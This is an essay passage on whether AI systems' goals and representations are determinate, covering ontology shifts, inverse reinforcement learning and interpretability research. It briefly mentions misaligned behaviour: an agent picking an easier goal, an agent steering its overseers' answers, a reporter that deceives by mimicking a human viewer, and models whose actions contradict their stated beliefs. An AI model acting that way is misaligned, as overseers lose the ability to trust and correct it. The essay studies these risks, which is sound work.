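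The theorem also has an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, which Carol flips 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

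Where a natural latent exists, there is also little doubt about how to translate it, because the readings that lead Alice to one value lead Bob to the matching value. In the ring of identical rooms, the readings don't settle the translation in this way. But natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee covers only observations that both models predict alike. An agent often changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction, and its goal may concern the very thing the old model got wrong.

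*Elementary condensation* describes a related theory that Sam Eisenstat proposed in 2025. According to this theory, a body of data has a correct set of concepts, and any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on them. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) starts from the opposite expectation, that human and AI pictures of the world don't align automatically. It recommends building a meeting point where the two can interact instead of looking for the one right ontology.

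### Rabbits and rabbit-years

In another invented example, an agent manages a nature reserve. In its old model, every rabbit lives for exactly one year. Its goal might be to have more rabbits or more rabbit-years (the total number of years that rabbits live). These two numbers are always equal in the old model, so the agent would rank all its options the same way under either goal.

The agent then learns that lifetimes vary, and it has to choose between two plans.

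| Plan | Rabbits | Rabbit-years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rabbits that live for one year each | 10 | 10 |
| Four rabbits that live for five years each | 4 | 20 |

An agent that wants rabbits should choose the ten, and one that wants rabbit-years should choose the four.

The engineers might decide to use the shortest bridge. Suppose the new model is a list of animals, each with its lifespan. The agent can count rabbits by counting the entries, but to find the rabbit-years it has to add up the lifespans, which takes a longer rule. Now suppose the new model is a list of momentary stages, with one snapshot of each living rabbit every summer. Counting the entries then gives the rabbit-years, and counting rabbits requires an extra rule about which snapshots show the same animal. The shortest bridge leads to ten rabbits with the first list and four with the second, although both lists describe the same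 reserve. Attempts to define the correct translation as the simplest one ran into the same dependence on vocabulary.

### How far is this like translation?

The problem resembles the linguist's in several ways.

| Translating a language | Changing a model |
|---|---|
| Observation sentences | Predicted sensor readings |
| A translation manual | A bridge |
| A proxy function | A symmetry of the model |
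| Choosing the simplest manual | Choosing the shortest bridge |

In both cases, the evidence constrains the match only where the two sides connect to observation, and more than one match may fit the evidence. The comparison is weakest in the third row. A proxy function reinterprets names and predicates together, so adopting it changes nothing that anyone says or does. Rotating the ring of rooms preserves every prediction, but the goal stays attached to room 1, so a different bridge sends the agent to a different place.

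In the old model, each rabbit lives exactly one year, so a proxy function can pair every rabbit with its own rabbit-year. Once the agent learns that lifetimes vary, this pairing no longer works, because one rabbit may have five rabbit-years. But each rabbit still has exactly one cosmic complement, the whole universe except for that rabbit, however long it lives. An agent that counts complements of rabbits will therefore choose the same plan as one that counts rabbits, in both the old model and the new one. So which objects an agent values may never affect its choices, or may affect them only after the agent learns something new.

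Quine's rival manuals would also have to fit what the speakers would say about a rabbit that lived for five years. The two rabbit goals only have to agree on the cases that the agent's old model allowed. A linguist can ask the villagers about a new case, but the old model provides no answer for rabbits that it ruled out.

### Agents with an answer and agents without one

Whether there is a fact about which goal the agent had depends partly on how it worked. Consider three programs that it might have used in the old model:

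- One adds 1 to the score for every rabbit.
- One adds each rabbit's lifespan, which was always 1.
- One looks up the score in a table that lists every plan the old model allowed.

All three gave the same scores. But the program that adds lifespans would have given 5 for a rabbit that lived five years, while the one that adds 1 would still have given 1. Both programs had dispositions that nothing had yet triggered, and Quine counts dispositions as facts. If the agent was adding lifespans, a bridge that makes it count rabbits changes its goal, however short the bridge is. The table has no entry for a five-year rabbit, so an agent that used it had no disposition to prefer either plan.

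A disposition may still be an accident. The programmer may have written "add 1" because it was quicker to type, even though the owners of the reserve always cared about how long the rabbits lived. A neural network trained only on one-year rabbits will return some score for a five-year one, but the score may change if someone describes the same rabbit differently. The agent is then much like the child who wanted to visit the North Pole and would have given different answers to different people.

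### Should the shortest bridge win?

If simplicity is *evidence*, the shortest bridge is a guess about something already settled, such as the agent's dispositions or the engineers' intentions. The guess is sensible if engineers usually have simple goals in mind and think in roughly the terms the new model uses. But it can be wrong, as *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) showed with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond.

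The system has a detailed model that predicts what a camera will show. The engineers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They hope for a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond in the system's model and says where it is, but they might get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers on the training examples as long as people judge all of those examples correctly. They disagree when a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it.

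The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but its length, unlike the direct translator's, doesn't depend on the system's model. If the system's model describes the world in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the route from it to "diamond" keeps getting longer. At some point the human simulator becomes the shorter of the two, and a rule that favours the shortest bridge selects the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising to penalise reporters that take a long time to compute their answers, but found that this could fail too. In this example there is a fact about where the diamond is, so the shortest bridge can be false as well as unwelcome.

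If simplicity is part of the *definition* of the right bridge, the shortest one can't be wrong. But then a clerk who switched the reserve's records from listing animals to listing yearly snapshots would change what the agent had wanted all along. Someone could prevent this by choosing one privileged vocabulary for measuring length, as Lewis did for meaning, but they would still have to explain why the rabbits' fate should depend on that vocabulary.

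If simplicity is only a convenience, the reason to choose the shortest bridge is that it saves some programming. That reason is good enough when the bridges lead to nearly the same actions, but it is a poor one when they lead to reserves as different as these two.

For the agent with the table, there may be no fact about which goal it had, so no bridge can misrepresent it. The choice of bridge still matters, because one plan produces six more rabbits and the other produces ten more years of rabbit life. Quine's linguist could get on equally well with the villagers using either manual, but the engineers would get a different reserve depending on which bridge they chose. They can have reasons to prefer one, such as how well the rabbits would live or why the owners wanted a reserve. These are reasons to adopt a goal, and they don't show that the agent already had it.

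### Stipulating, averaging and asking

The engineers could *stipulate* that rabbit-years count from now on. This is quick, and it is honest if they record it as a new decision. But whoever makes the decision can choose the goal they prefer, so an agent allowed to make it could choose whichever goal was easier to satisfy.

They could also average over the bridges, as de Blanc's method does when it divides the middle of the corridor between two old squares. Let p be the weight on counting rabbits and 1 − p the weight on counting rabbit-years. The ten short-lived rabbits score 10 whatever p is. The four long-lived rabbits score 4p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 16p, which is more than 10 if p is less than 0.625. With equal weights, the agent chooses the four long-lived rabbits.

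But the result depends on the units. If the agent measures rabbit life in decades, equal weights give the ten rabbits 5.5 and the four rabbits 3, which reverses the decision. If it scores each goal from 0 for the worse plan to 1 for the better, the plans tie. The old model offers some reason to use years, since one rabbit counted as exactly one rabbit-year in it. The weights also need a basis. If the agent used one of the two counting programs and nobody remembers which, the weight p can be the probability that it was counting rabbits. If it used the table, p isn't the probability of anything, so choosing a weight is another way of stipulating.

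Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of goals, especially when different interpretations call for different plans. The programmers may know what they intended, and if they had no view, they can consult the people who own or visit the reserve. Their answers may depend on how the agent puts the question, so the agent shouldn't be able to gain by getting a particular answer. Arbital proposes that the agent treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past, which it can't change.

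The agent also has to notice that there is a question to ask. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* contrasts a dog with a diamond. If surgery turned every molecule in a dog into its mirror image, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because it couldn't digest any food on earth. The same change wouldn't harm a diamond. People who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label thousands of healthy dogs without giving a system any reason to treat the dog and the diamond differently.

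One reply in that discussion is that the system doesn't have to classify every case. It can label some ambiguous and look for a plan that avoids them. In the reserve, a plan under which ten rabbits lived for two years each would give 10 rabbits and 20 rabbit-years, matching the better of the other two plans on each count. If such a plan is available, the agent can follow it without anyone deciding what the old goal was.

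Without such a plan, the agent has to find someone to ask, but "programmer" is also a term in its old model. An agent that learned to think of programmers as things made of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields in its new model. The critic who thought an agent could relearn such words would expect it to recognise its programmers, and in ordinary cases it probably would. But they may have died, left the company, or handed the work to another AI system. While the old model still works, the engineers would do well to specify who should answer in these cases.

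## Can behaviour show what an AI system wants?

When nobody who knows an AI system's goal is available, an observer may have to infer it from the system's behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with the system's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

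This is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a score for it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

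Knowing which reward engineers used to train an AI system is not enough to determine its goals, because the trained system may pursue something else. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a theory that could predict an AI system's goals from its training would be an important advance.

### Three explanations of a watered plant

In an invented example, a household robot waters a dry plant when it could have left it dry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of such behaviour into two parts. The reward R represents how much the agent wants each thing. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They wrote about machines that infer what humans want, but the same mathematics applies when humans infer what a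 machine wants.

| Planner | Reward for watering | Reward for leaving | What the robot does | What a good planner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | waters | water |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | waters | leave |
| Indifferent: waters whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | waters | either |

More observation won't help us tell these pairs of planners and rewards apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, much as Quine's rival translation manuals fit everything the villagers are disposed to say. Any reward can still fit any policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and follows that policy.

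Suppose someone builds a second robot to serve the first one's goal, and rewards range from −1 to 1. If the second robot always waters the plant, the true reward might be −1 for watering and 1 for leaving it, so the robot would do 2 points worse than it could have. Always leaving the plant carries the same risk. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy chosen without knowing the reward, there is some reward for which it loses at least half the maximum possible loss.

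They also give an example in which both explanations are easy to believe. Alice is playing poker with Bob and matches his bet, so they compare hands. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her choice, although they give her opposite goals.

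The anti-rational pair resembles Massey's dual manual, which translates what the villagers say as its opposite and then treats them as denying that opposite. In both cases, two reversals cancel out. One could even say that the anti-rational robot wants the plant watered and that the observer has only written its wants with a minus sign. This is harmless as long as the reward and the planner are used together. But if an engineer copies the reward into a robot with an ordinary planner, only one reversal remains, and the new robot will try to keep the plant from being watered. A translator who uses Massey's dictionary but forgets about the denials makes the same mistake.

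### A few extra symbols

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that the odd pairs are almost as simple as any other. If so, an observer would struggle to exclude the odd pairs on grounds of complexity, even though they seem needlessly complicated.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
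2. Anyone who has the policy can build three odd pairs with a few more instructions. One is an indifferent planner that follows the policy, with a reward of zero. Another is a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy says, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The last reverses both parts of that pair.
3. So these three pairs are within a few instructions of the shortest possible.

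If the shortest program for the robot's policy takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take at most 20, the odd pairs take at most 10,020 bits, and any pair that fits the policy takes at least 9,980.

The argument assumes a programming language that can express those instructions briefly, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the argument fails in some contrived languages. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, the odd pairs remain simple if the measure of simplicity includes running time as well as length.

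They then argue that a sensible pair is longer because it has to separate an agent's wants from its mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of each mistake like this. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and their answers may change with the order of the questions.

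This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. A sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If the robot's program consists of a goal and a search for ways to reach it, the shortest program for its policy may contain exactly those two parts. The odd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they are built from the policy.

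Preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out one that reverses both the goal and the search. A program that looks for the lowest score is about as short as one that looks for the highest, so the observer still could not tell whether the system has a given goal or its opposite.

In physics, choosing between theories that make the same predictions may have no practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory to launch a satellite. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI system built to satisfy one may act very differently from a system built to satisfy the other. A comment on that page gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. This behaviour fits an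 account on which drinking coffee is a mistake as well as one on which avoiding heroin is a mistake.

### Are normative assumptions just charity?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that she can't derive from observation. She might assume that the agent is roughly rational or, in an example from *Normative assumptions*, that people are right about what they say they regret. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, and infer that people must already share assumptions of this kind.

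Some of these assumptions are familiar principles of interpretation. The assumption that an agent mostly does what serves its goals is Lewis's requirement of rationalisation, which goes naturally with charity. It excludes the anti-rational robot. The assumption that the agent makes the mistakes we would make in its place is the principle of humanity. But any assumption that separates pairs with the same policy can be a normative assumption, so the class is wider than either principle. Normative assumptions also differ in status from charity. Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs at all without being mostly right, whereas a designer chooses normative assumptions, and another designer might choose different ones.

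The two principles can also lead to different interpretations. Suppose the robot waters a plastic plant. If we assume it is fully rational, it wants plastic plants watered, but if we assume it makes mistakes as we do, it probably wants living plants watered and thought this one was real.

The principle of humanity is hard to apply to AI systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can usually guess an animal's drives, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We have no comparable list for language models, and researchers dispute whether they have drives at all. An interpreter therefore has very little basis for judging what she would want in a language model's place.

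### When the observer knows how the system chooses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between rewards an observer who knows the planner could not detect even with unlimited data.

One of them is potential shaping. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), which is zero where the task has ended, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the factor by which the system discounts reward for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, Φ(hall) is 10 and Φ is 0 everywhere else. The robot gets an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the hall and loses 10 for leaving it one step later, which counts as 9 after discounting. These changes cancel, so the robot takes the same route whether or not its reward function includes them.

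Another undetectable difference involves actions with uncertain results. The robot can use a door that jams half the time or take the stairs, an option worth 4.

| | Door opens | Door jams | Average for the door now | Value of the door once someone repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reward B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The robot uses the door under both rewards because 5 is more than 4. After the repair, it still uses the door under A but takes the stairs under B. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer can't use the data to distinguish rewards with the same average, the inferred reward can take any value for actions whose possible outcomes have changed. Their result requires rewards that depend on both the action and what happens after it.

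How much an observer can learn also depends on how the system makes mistakes. A perfect planner always picks the better option, whether it is slightly better or much better. A Boltzmann-rational planner picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and an observer can infer the strength of its preferences from how often it picks each option. With β = 1, it chooses an option worth 2 over one worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and an option worth 5 over one worth 1 about 98 per cent of the time.

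| Unlimited data about | Changes to the reward that the observer can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann-rational system's choices in every situation | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour | Changes to the reward for impossible events |

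The comparisons in the last row reveal almost the whole reward, but only if the system's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that little research has examined what happens when the observer has the wrong model of the planner.

### What more evidence can settle

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potential shaping to systems with infinitely many possible situations, and adds that rewards in situations the system never visits are also undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a rule that picks one reward from each group of rewards that predict the same choices. The choice within a group is a convention, like the choice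 of zero on a temperature scale.

Watching the system in other environments helps if those environments test the right differences. In the door example, one visit after the repair would distinguish A from B, even if a hundred visits before it had not. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two environments. A reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned only in the second can fail when the system moves to the first.

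Information about the planner also helps, though less so when it is weak. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a system that is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the system's average loss from poor choices will shrink towards zero, she can find its preferred action in each situation but can't say anything general about how it ranks the other actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses an agent's choices in two or more environments to infer both what the agent wants and how much utility it loses by attending to its surroundings. The method yields a range of possible answers and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

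An observer can also ask the system about its beliefs and goals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test for stated beliefs. Suppose a language model says that each of 100 patients has a 50 per cent chance of infection, then treats 45 of the 50 who are infected and only 5 of the 50 who aren't. Its choices must depend on something that its stated beliefs leave out, so it can't have been acting on those beliefs, whatever its reward function. The test can expose a false report about beliefs, but a system that passes it could still have many different goals. The observer can't simply take the system's word about those goals either, because a conversational model's statements are also behaviour that she has to interpret.

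Other methods add an assumption to choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. A reward that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids such rewards by choosing a reward under which the observed agents do much better than a policy known or assumed to be bad. Someone has to say which policy is bad, and that is a normative assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects explanations in which the agent's goal changes as rarely as possible. This kind of simplicity is evidence for an explanation if goals do change rarely.

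### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict what the system will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to make a certain outcome as common as possible. It has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds. Then some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier data, but they give these success rates:

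| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new drug, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will switch treatments if it has learned the model in the last row but not if it has learned the other, and its earlier behaviour doesn't show which it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out an action in new conditions. This is more likely if those conditions were common in the earlier data. Ruling out an action could be enough for safety if that action is the dangerous one.

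### Which differences change what the system does?

In the next table, the observer knows all of the system's behaviour in its present surroundings. The last column is about a second system that plans well and pursues the reward she has inferred.

| What remains open | Could it change what the observed system does in new surroundings? | Could it change what the second system does? |
|---|---|---|
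| The scale of the rewards | no | no |
| Potential shaping | no | no |
| How an action's average reward is divided among its possible results | yes | yes, in new surroundings |
| Rewards in situations the system never reaches | yes | yes, if it can reach them |
| The observed system's beliefs about how the world works | yes | no, if it has its own |
| Whether both the goal and the planner are reversed | no | yes |

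Nobody needs to settle the scale of the rewards. Observing the system in well-chosen new surroundings can reduce uncertainty about results, unvisited situations and beliefs. It can't show whether the goal and the planner are both reversed, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour everywhere.

A similar problem arises with a single system when engineers improve its planner. Suppose they give the robot that waters plastic plants a better way of recognising living ones. It will now leave the plastic plants alone if it had wanted living plants watered, but will carry on if it had wanted anything plant-shaped watered. Both explanations fitted everything the robot would have done with its old planner, so the engineers couldn't have used that behaviour to predict the result.

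## Does looking inside an AI system settle what it wants?

Unlike a linguist studying a villager, the engineers who own the robot that waters plastic plants can look inside it and read every number. If its program is a neural network, those numbers are the weights it learned in training and the activations it computes for each input. The engineers can record them all, change any of them and run the network again.

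Quine and Lewis would have disagreed about how much looking inside an AI system helps. Quine held that a difference in wiring that never affects behaviour is not a difference in meaning, while Lewis let his interpreter use every physical fact about Karl, the person being interpreted. Nobody could inspect a human speaker's brain closely enough for the dispute to matter, but engineers can inspect AI systems that closely, so they need to know who was right.

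### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, restates Lewis's problem for computers. The task is to work out what a system believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings.

He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to tell what a system wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole sentence isn't enough, because a system that represents "An earthquake has happened" could believe it or have it as a goal.

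Chalmers therefore proposes a *thought log*, a running record of a system's beliefs and goals. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The log can't be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He uses "goal" loosely enough that a thermostat can have one, to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds.

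Anyone writing such a log needs a rule for deciding what an internal state represents. Philosophers have proposed many, and Chalmers finds two principles behind most of them:

- **Information.** A state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system learned.
- **Use.** A state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. For example, a system wants p, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true.

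One experiment he describes used both. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes, small programs that read the network's activations, to detect whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

Chalmers thinks neither principle is enough by itself. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts like democracy, and theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies".

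The robot's plastic plants raise the same problem as Fodor's example of a state that responds to dogs and some horses. If a state is active for both living and plastic plants, and every plant in the robot's training was alive, the correlations in training don't show whether the state represents living plants or anything plant-shaped. An image classifier that learned about wolves only from photographs of them in snow raises a similar problem, which *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares to "gavagai". How the robot uses the state may help show what it represents. If the state also leads the robot to predict that the thing will grow, it works like a belief about a living plant.

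Goals are harder to find than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for tiles because they can see where the tiles are, but they have no examples of networks whose goals they already know. They could find the beliefs first and infer the goals from those. For example, Alice, the poker player, matched Bob's bet either to win money or to flatter him by losing. If an AI system matched a bet like this, and a reliable probe showed that it believed it had the weaker hand, we could rule out the explanation that it expected to win.

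### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Working out a network's goal from the inside requires knowing what the network computes on the way to its answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one account of that computation is correct in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example was a network that computes XOR, answering 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

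In an invented example, two neurons in such a network always have the same activations.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 may detect whether at least one input is 1 (an activation of 1 or more) and neuron 2 whether both are (an activation of 2), or their roles may be reversed. Either way, the network outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both.

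Observation alone can't distinguish these readings, but we can test them by changing an activation inside the network, which a linguist can't do to a villager. We give the network the inputs 0 and 1, but replace neuron 1's activation with 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. On the first reading, neuron 1 still indicates that at least one input is 1 and neuron 2 still indicates that they aren't both 1, so the answer should be 1. On the second reading, neuron 1 now indicates that both inputs are 1, so the answer should be 0.

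Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies on a network small enough to search thoroughly, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that never made a mistake. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical step whose values fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

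The second strategy was to start with two algorithms for XOR and look for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as one of the algorithms predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So swaps rule out many readings, but not all.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but only up to four tasks.

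Some of these explanations may not conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both could be right if the network computes its answer twice. A network might also use different mechanisms for different examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from variants of one task can share few connections, and takes this as evidence that a model uses several mechanisms. Hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit are harder to reconcile.

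One could choose the explanation with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would work, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one extra node. In their experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

### When the map does the work

Researchers often look for an algorithm's steps in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They use an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and can convert that list back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the activations.

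Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this limit, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for the same task. The match holds for every swap of values that the network and the algorithm produce from real inputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every answer remains possible from each layer. The first assumption makes the result less surprising, because if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed at that point.

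Sutter and colleagues also tried this with language models, using texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one.

With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size, although only the two larger models had learned the task. It also perfectly matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing about who gets the mango, so the map must have supplied what those models lacked. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model had finished training.

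One way to catch such maps is to test them on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the maps failed. This test doesn't depend on simplicity, but it isn't conclusive, because in the other experiments the maps worked on examples they hadn't been trained on.

The usual solution is to allow only linear maps, which brings simplicity back as a tie-breaker. It can again play three roles:

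- If it is *evidence*, we need a reason to think that networks store information linearly. There is one, since a layer usually begins by multiplying the previous layer's activations by its weights and adding them up. But researchers have found some information that networks don't store linearly.
- If it is part of the *definition*, a network computes only what a linear map can find in it. A network that stored a step in a more complicated way and relied on it for every answer would then not count as computing that step.
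- If it is a *convenience*, linear maps are only easier to find.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps because the maps' success roughly tracks the network's own ability, but they admit they can't justify this trust formally. They know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against the quality of the match.

### What two models have to share

The strongest opposing argument is the theorem about natural latents, which are quantities guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that children learn new words from a few examples, so children must already have narrowed down the possible meanings.

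To state the theorem's two conditions in symbols, let X₁ and X₂ be the observations about which an engineer and an AI system make the same predictions, and let Λ be the unobserved quantity in the engineer's model.

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so Λ explains the whole connection between the observations.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either observation is enough to work out Λ.

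For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. If we can tell the bicycle's colour from either patch, the colour meets the redundancy condition. But if we can also tell from either patch how sunny the day was, the colour doesn't explain everything the patches have in common, so it doesn't meet the mediation condition. The colour and the sunshine together might meet both conditions.

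If Λ is natural, any quantity Λ′ in the AI system's model that meets the mediation condition determines Λ. This also holds approximately. If Λ′ falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits and each observation alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then Λ′ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ.

This guarantees that the information is there, but not that the system uses it. An AI system could meet the mediation condition by storing one patch of the photograph unchanged. The colour would then be in its model only in the sense that someone could work it out, perhaps using a complicated map like those that matched the random networks.

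The conditions also allow a kind of proxy function. If we replace each value of Λ with a different value, one to one, the result still meets both conditions. From the observations, we can match each of the engineer's values with one of the system's, but we can't determine whether "red" describes the bicycle or the whole universe except for the bicycle.

Our robot's goal would be a natural latent if we could learn it by watching the robot on either Monday or Tuesday, and if it were the only thing connecting the robot's behaviour on the two days. By the theorem, any model that fully explained this connection would then have to contain the goal. But the robot's habits and mistakes also last from one day to the next, so watching it on either day teaches us its policy, which is the combined effect of its goal and its planner. The theorem doesn't give us a way to separate the two.

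### Putting activations into words

Researchers have also tried translating a network's internal signals directly. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), an early attempt, dealt with the messages that artificial agents learn to send each other. It took the meaning of a message to be what a listener should believe about the speaker after receiving it. If a speaker in situation x sends message z with probability p(z | x), then the listener's belief, given her own situation y, is

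p(x | z, y) = p(z | x) p(x, y) / Σₓ′ p(z | x′) p(x′, y).

Two messages have the same meaning if they lead to the same belief in every situation where they occur. The paper measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose a robot at a crossing sends a signal that should make a listener 90 per cent sure that it is about to cross. The phrase "I'm coming through" would make her 80 per cent sure, and "After you" would make her 20 per cent sure. The first phrase diverges from the signal by about 0.05 bits and the second by about 1.65 bits, so we should translate the signal as "I'm coming through".

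This works without a dictionary, but someone has to list the situations that the beliefs are about. It also can't distinguish "There's a rabbit" from "There's an undetached rabbit part", since both lead to the same belief about where the speaker is and what is in front of it.

More recent methods use language models as translators. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models on about a million examples. Researchers can ask an oracle directly about a model's beliefs. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", and repeated the question with the options reversed because the order could affect the answer.

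An oracle's answers are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which would reveal nothing about the model's own view. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the answers come with no measure of certainty, and in an earlier test about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

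A *natural language autoencoder* has a built-in check on its descriptions. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reward is 0 if the two point the same way and −4 if they point in opposite directions.

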